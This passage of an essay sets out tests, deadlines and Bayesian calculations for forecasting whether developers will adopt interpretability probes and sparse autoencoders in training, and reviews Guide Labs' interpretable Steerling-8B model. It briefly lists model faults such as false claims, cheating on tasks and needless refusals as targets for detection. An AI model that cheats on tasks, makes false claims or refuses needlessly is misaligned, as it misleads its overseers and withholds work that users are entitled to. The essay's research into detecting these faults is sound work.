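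Agents also speed up the simpler methods. The same agent that interprets activations can write test prompts, search the training data and compare two versions of a model. Suppose an investigation with interpretability tools takes ten days of expert work and an ordinary one takes two. If agents make both ten times faster, the ordinary investigation still takes a fifth of the time, but the difference shrinks from eight days to less than one. Developers might then routinely use interpretability tools when ordinary debugging fails.

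## What would count against the forecast

Anyone who expects developers to adopt interpretability tools once the tools mature can explain a lack of adoption by saying that it is still early, as easily after 20 years as after two. Even a sceptic in the written debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, who calls current work far from useful, allows that it could slowly become more powerful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* distinguishes the belief that some future SAE might prove useful from the belief that today's SAEs are good. Experiments on existing tools can refute only the belief about today's SAEs.

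Interpretability and probing tools may still be at an early stage. But if people judge a tool's maturity by whether developers use it, then predicting that developers will adopt these tools once they mature is circular. Testing the forecast requires a definition of maturity that doesn't depend on adoption, and a date by which the tools should meet it.

### A definition of maturity

A tool is mature for a given use if it meets four conditions:

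- Accuracy: on data from a source its makers did not train it on, it does at least as well as the best baseline.
- Cost: it reaches that accuracy for no more than the baseline's total cost, including labels, computing and staff time.
- Scale: someone has shown that it works on a model about as capable as the best ones on sale.
- Ease of use: engineers with no background in interpretability can follow the documentation and get the published result.

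A tool would meet the condition on scale even if a developer tried it once on a large model and never used it again. A tool could therefore be mature but unused, which should not last if the readiness view is right.

If a tool is used in a loss or reward, the new data should include answers from a model trained against that tool. Researchers can collect these by training an open model. This makes the definition stricter, but it also lets supporters of the forecast dismiss any signal that breaks down in training as immature. A deadline limits how long they can do this.

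The cost comparison between a probe and an LLM judge depends on how many training runs a developer does, so a fair comparison has to state that number. Suppose the labels cost 10 units for either method, and each training run then costs 1 unit with a probe or 9 with a judge. After one run the totals are 11 and 19, so the probe saves 42%. After ten runs they are 20 and 100, and it saves 80%.

Accuracy here means accuracy on a task that a developer cares about, because the scores used to rank SAEs are not always reliable. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined SAEBench, the standard set of such scores. It re-measured the same SAE with new random seeds, compared the scores with the truth on artificial SAEs, and checked whether they distinguished SAEs at different points in training. Two of the scores failed more than one check, and the paper advises against using them.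 SAEs could improve for years on scores like these without becoming more useful to a developer.

The forecasters' own dates suggest a deadline of the end of 2028. Amodei wants reliable detection of most problems by 2027. Goodfire's Eric Ho predicts that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Grading factual claims with a probe is a much narrower task than decoding a whole network, so on Ho's timetable some tools for training should mature by then. Someone who relies on Amodei's longer range of 2030 to 2035 could reasonably set a later deadline, but should name it in advance.

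### Five tests

The tests below cover Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, four developers that have published work on their own models' internals. A developer "documents" a use by describing it in a system card, technical report or similar publication about a released model.

A mature tool that stays unused would be the most direct evidence against the forecast. If a tool meets all four conditions by the end of 2028, and none of the four developers has documented using it or a successor in training by the end of 2030, the forecast has failed for that tool. Two years is long enough for each company to train several models.

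The forecast could also fail because no tool matures. To check this, researchers could choose ten faults that matter to developers, such as false claims, cheating on tasks and needless refusals. For each fault, they would train a model of at least 100 billion parameters twice, once with the best internal signal and once with the best ordinary method, using the same labels and total budget. If, by the end of 2028, internal signals outperform ordinary methods by more than the margin of error on two faults or fewer, the ordinary methods have stayed ahead. The tests that Kantamneni and colleagues ran on SAE probes, with strong baselines, are a good template. The internal method needs equally careful tuning, as Jørgensen and Hansen showed by choosing better SAE entries.

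Adoption might stop at monitoring, meaning that by the end of 2028 at least three of the four developers routinely run probes on users' traffic or on their own agents, but none documents using an internal signal in training. This would be only weak evidence against the readiness view, on which monitoring can be a step towards training. It would be stronger evidence if the companies were already running probes throughout their reinforcement learning, because they would then have little engineering left to do.

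The forecast would also be weaker if, by the end of 2028, two of the teams at Goodfire, Alibaba and Google DeepMind said that they had stopped trying to use internal signals in training because other methods worked as well. This would be informative because the people who know a tool best are usually the last to lose faith in it. Companies seldom announce failures, so two years without a new training result from a team would also count against the forecast, though less strongly. Replacing one internal tool with another would not count. DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because probes had worked better. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* criticizes SAEs for "missing the bigger picture", and The Cognitive Revolution describes McGrath's emphasis on newer methods that study the geometric structures in which concepts sit. Goodfire still expects to read activations,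 so its change of method fits the readiness view.

Passing the last test would be evidence for the forecast. By the end of 2028, one of the four developers would have to publish an ablation (an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes) for a released model. It would compare three versions of the same training: one with the internal signal, one without it, and one with the best ordinary method in its place. The version with the signal would have to beat both others by more than the margin of error. The comparison with the ordinary method is needed because a gain might come from something other than the signal, such as the extra bad examples in Alibaba's work on repetition. A system card saying that a developer used SAEs in training would reach the third rung of the ladder but would not show that the SAEs helped.

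The rival explanations lead to different expectations:

| Outcome | Readiness view | Simpler methods do as well | Signals fail when optimised | Deliberate restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mature tool stays unused in training (end of 2030) | Unlikely | Likely | Does not arise, because no training tool matures | Likely |
| Baselines stay ahead at equal cost (end of 2028) | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | No clear prediction |
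| Adoption stops at monitoring (end of 2028) | Possible, as a stage | Likely | Likely | Likely, with growing use in audits |
| Expert teams give up on training signals (end of 2028) | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Possible, with safety as the stated reason |
| An ablation shows a gain (end of 2028) | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible for faults unrelated to safety |

The columns for simpler methods and for failed signals are nearly the same, so these outcomes would do little to distinguish the two explanations. Comparing a probe with a judge before training, then tracking the probe's accuracy during training, could distinguish them. If the probe detects a fault no better than the judge before training, simpler methods are the better explanation. If the probe is clearly better at first but loses accuracy during training, the signal failed under optimisation.

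### Public forecasting questions

Some public forecasting questions come close to these tests. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* is based on a list Casper made of ten things that Anthropic's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet might contain, with a probability for each. He was confident of demonstrations, such as showing people the text that activates an entry (99%), and doubtful of results that would compete with other methods, such as fine-tuning through an SAE and beating LoRA (20%) or fixing a fault absent from the SAE's training data (5%). Only the first three came true in the paper. The question asked whether people would achieve at least eight of the ten, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, by 26 May 2025, and it resolved "no".

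That answer counts against the forecast less than it seems to. Casper's ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected that paper to achieve fewer than four of the ten. A threshold of eight was high even with an extra year, and the answer would have been "no" whether researchers made no progress that year or achieved four more.

Another Manifold question was whether someone would intentionally train a model costing over $30 million to be more mechanistically interpretable by the end of 2027. In late 2024 its price implied a 57% chance, according to a list of related questions on the page for *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?*. The question is closely related to this forecast, but a "yes" would not show that interpretability had become a standard training tool, because a company could train such a model purely for safety and accept a worse product.

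*What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* asks how much the top-earning company will make from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, with answer ranges from under $100,000 to over $1 billion. Its author will estimate the answer in January 2030. The question counts revenue that an AI lab gains by using interpretability to specify what people want from a system, which would be good evidence that interpretability had been absorbed into training. But it also counts fees that consultants charge to show regulators that an insurer's model does not discriminate by race, so a figure of $100 million could come entirely from compliance work.

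### How far an observation should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that an observation justifies. For two explanations, A and B, the probability of A after the observation is

prior of A × likelihood under A / (prior of A × likelihood under A + prior of B × likelihood under B)

The likelihood is the chance of making the observation if the explanation is true. A is the readiness view, B is the claim that cheaper methods do as well, and each starts with a probability of 50%. The likelihoods are illustrative.

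Suppose developers adopt the tools for monitoring only, which has a likelihood of 0.6 under the readiness view and 0.5 under its rival. The readiness view then has a probability of

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 55%

Both explanations expected the outcome, so it barely changes the odds. Now suppose instead that the tools mature and, years later, nobody has documented using them in training. With likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.8, the probability of the readiness view falls to

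0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

The result in this example depends mostly on the definition of maturity. A supporter of the readiness view who can call the tools immature at any time expects non-use as much as the rival does. The likelihood of non-use under the readiness view then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the view's probability stays at 50% however many years pass without use.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 80% for the readiness view would end at 50% after the same observation. Applying the updates for monitoring and for non-use one after the other would double-count the fact that developers do not train on the signals, because both observations include it.

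A published ablation would change the odds more than the lack of one. If the readiness view starts at 50%, and the chance of seeing an ablation published by the deadline is 30% under that view and 5% under the rival view, then seeing one would raise the readiness view to 86%. Seeing none would lower it only to 42%, since even a company that had gained from an internal signal might not publish the comparison.

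The calculation also includes only two explanations, so it may assign the rival some probability that belongs to another. A third possibility is that developers deliberately keep the tools out of training to preserve them as a check. If all three explanations start out equally likely, and non-use has a likelihood of 0.8 under restraint as well, then observing non-use leaves the readiness view at 11% and the other two at 44% each. Non-use alone cannot show whether developers are exercising restraint or found the tools unnecessary.

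### Secret use and partial adoption

Developers may train on internal signals and say nothing. The likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.8 assume that any use becomes public, so that the chance of use is 80% under the readiness view and 20% under its rival. If developers disclose only half of such uses, the chance of finding no documented use becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 under the readiness view

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 under its rival

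and the readiness view ends at 40% instead of 20%. Secrecy weakens the evidence without removing it. Patents, job advertisements and accounts from former staff can reveal some undisclosed use, though they rarely show whether it helped.

Developers might also adopt probes for training but not SAEs. The forecast would then be right about probes and wrong about SAEs, so a forecaster should say which tools it covers. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) expects SAEs to be better suited to finding concepts nobody has listed than to acting on known ones. If so, SAEs might never be part of a loss or reward but could be used routinely to look for surprises in training data. Removing data because of what an SAE revealed would count as use in training if the next model improved.

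Like a probe, an ordinary reward model computes its score from activations, and developers have used reward models for years, so the forecast would already be true under a loose definition of probing. For these tests, a signal counts only if it comes from the activations of the model being trained, or of a copy of it, and represents a property that people have identified. A network that a developer trains as a whole to predict preferences does not count.

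### Models built to be interpretable

The hardest outcome to classify is one in which developers stop analysing ordinary models and instead build models designed to be interpretable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, describes their aim as making the explanation inseparable from the computation. For a long time this worked only for simple models such as linear regression, but according to the survey, recent work suggests that large models can be transparent too. Another approach is circuit sparsity, which *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites as progress towards fully understanding how networks work.

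The most detailed test at scale comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then placed a "concept module" between the model's last layer and its output. It replaces the activation h with

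h̄ = k + u + ε

where k is a sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a sum of directions for concepts that the model finds for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. If the concept "baseball" adds 2 to the score for "pitcher", removing that contribution at this point lowers the score by 2.

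The training loss has four terms:

loss = language loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × independence loss

The concept loss penalises the model for failing to recognise the labelled concepts in a passage. The reconstruction loss keeps the remainder small, and the independence loss reduces how much of k's information is repeated in u. Early in training, the system often replaces the model's concept predictions with the correct labels, so that the model does not learn to encode other information in its predictions.

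To measure how the module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, using computing budgets that spanned a thousandfold range. They conclude that it shifts performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. The module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but 4% in Steerling, and would fall below 1% at frontier scale. They used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was 2.72. On benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

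These comparisons do not settle how much the module hurts performance at larger sizes. Guide Labs did not compare Steerling with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module, and the other open models also differ from it in data, design and computing budget. Among the small models, losses fall faster with scale when the module is included, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the smallest ones, whose concept library is far too large for them.

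Interpretability improved with scale on all four of Guide Labs' measures, and *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that larger models separate concepts more cleanly, while more data brings the concepts closer to human meanings. However, one of the measures, "concept contribution", can be high even when concepts with human labels contribute little. It is the share of the output that passes through the labeled concepts (k) and the unlabeled ones (u) instead of the remainder (ε), and Steerling scored 0.876. If k contributes 1, u contributes 6 and ε contributes 1, the score is 7/8, or 0.875, although the labeled concepts supply only an eighth of the total. The team also says it does not claim that a person could understand the entire model. The layers that decide which concepts are present are still an ordinary transformer.

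If leading developers adopted this design, interpretability would be part of training from the first step, and the forecast would come true in a broad sense. But the reasoning behind the readiness view would look weaker. Madsen and colleagues argue that probes and SAEs fall short because models aren't trained to make the tools' explanations valid, not because the methods are young. If so, such tools may never mature on ordinary models.

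Adoption of the design would count against the forecast only if it also met the definition of absorption. Guide Labs argues that the module adds little overhead, but doesn't claim that it raises benchmark scores. The module's benefits are that developers can trace an output to concepts and similar training texts, and can correct behaviour without retraining. Adoption would meet the definition if a developer chose the design because these abilities made faults easier to fix.

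Steerling is too small to settle the matter. Its training took 7.6 × 10²² operations. Assuming roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and $3 per hour for each chip, that comes to about 53,000 chip-hours and $160,000, before data labelling and failed runs. This is far below the $30 million in the Manifold question. A suitable threshold would be for one of the four developers to release a model with such a module by the end of 2028, with evidence that it was better, or cheaper to build or repair, than an otherwise identical model trained without the module.
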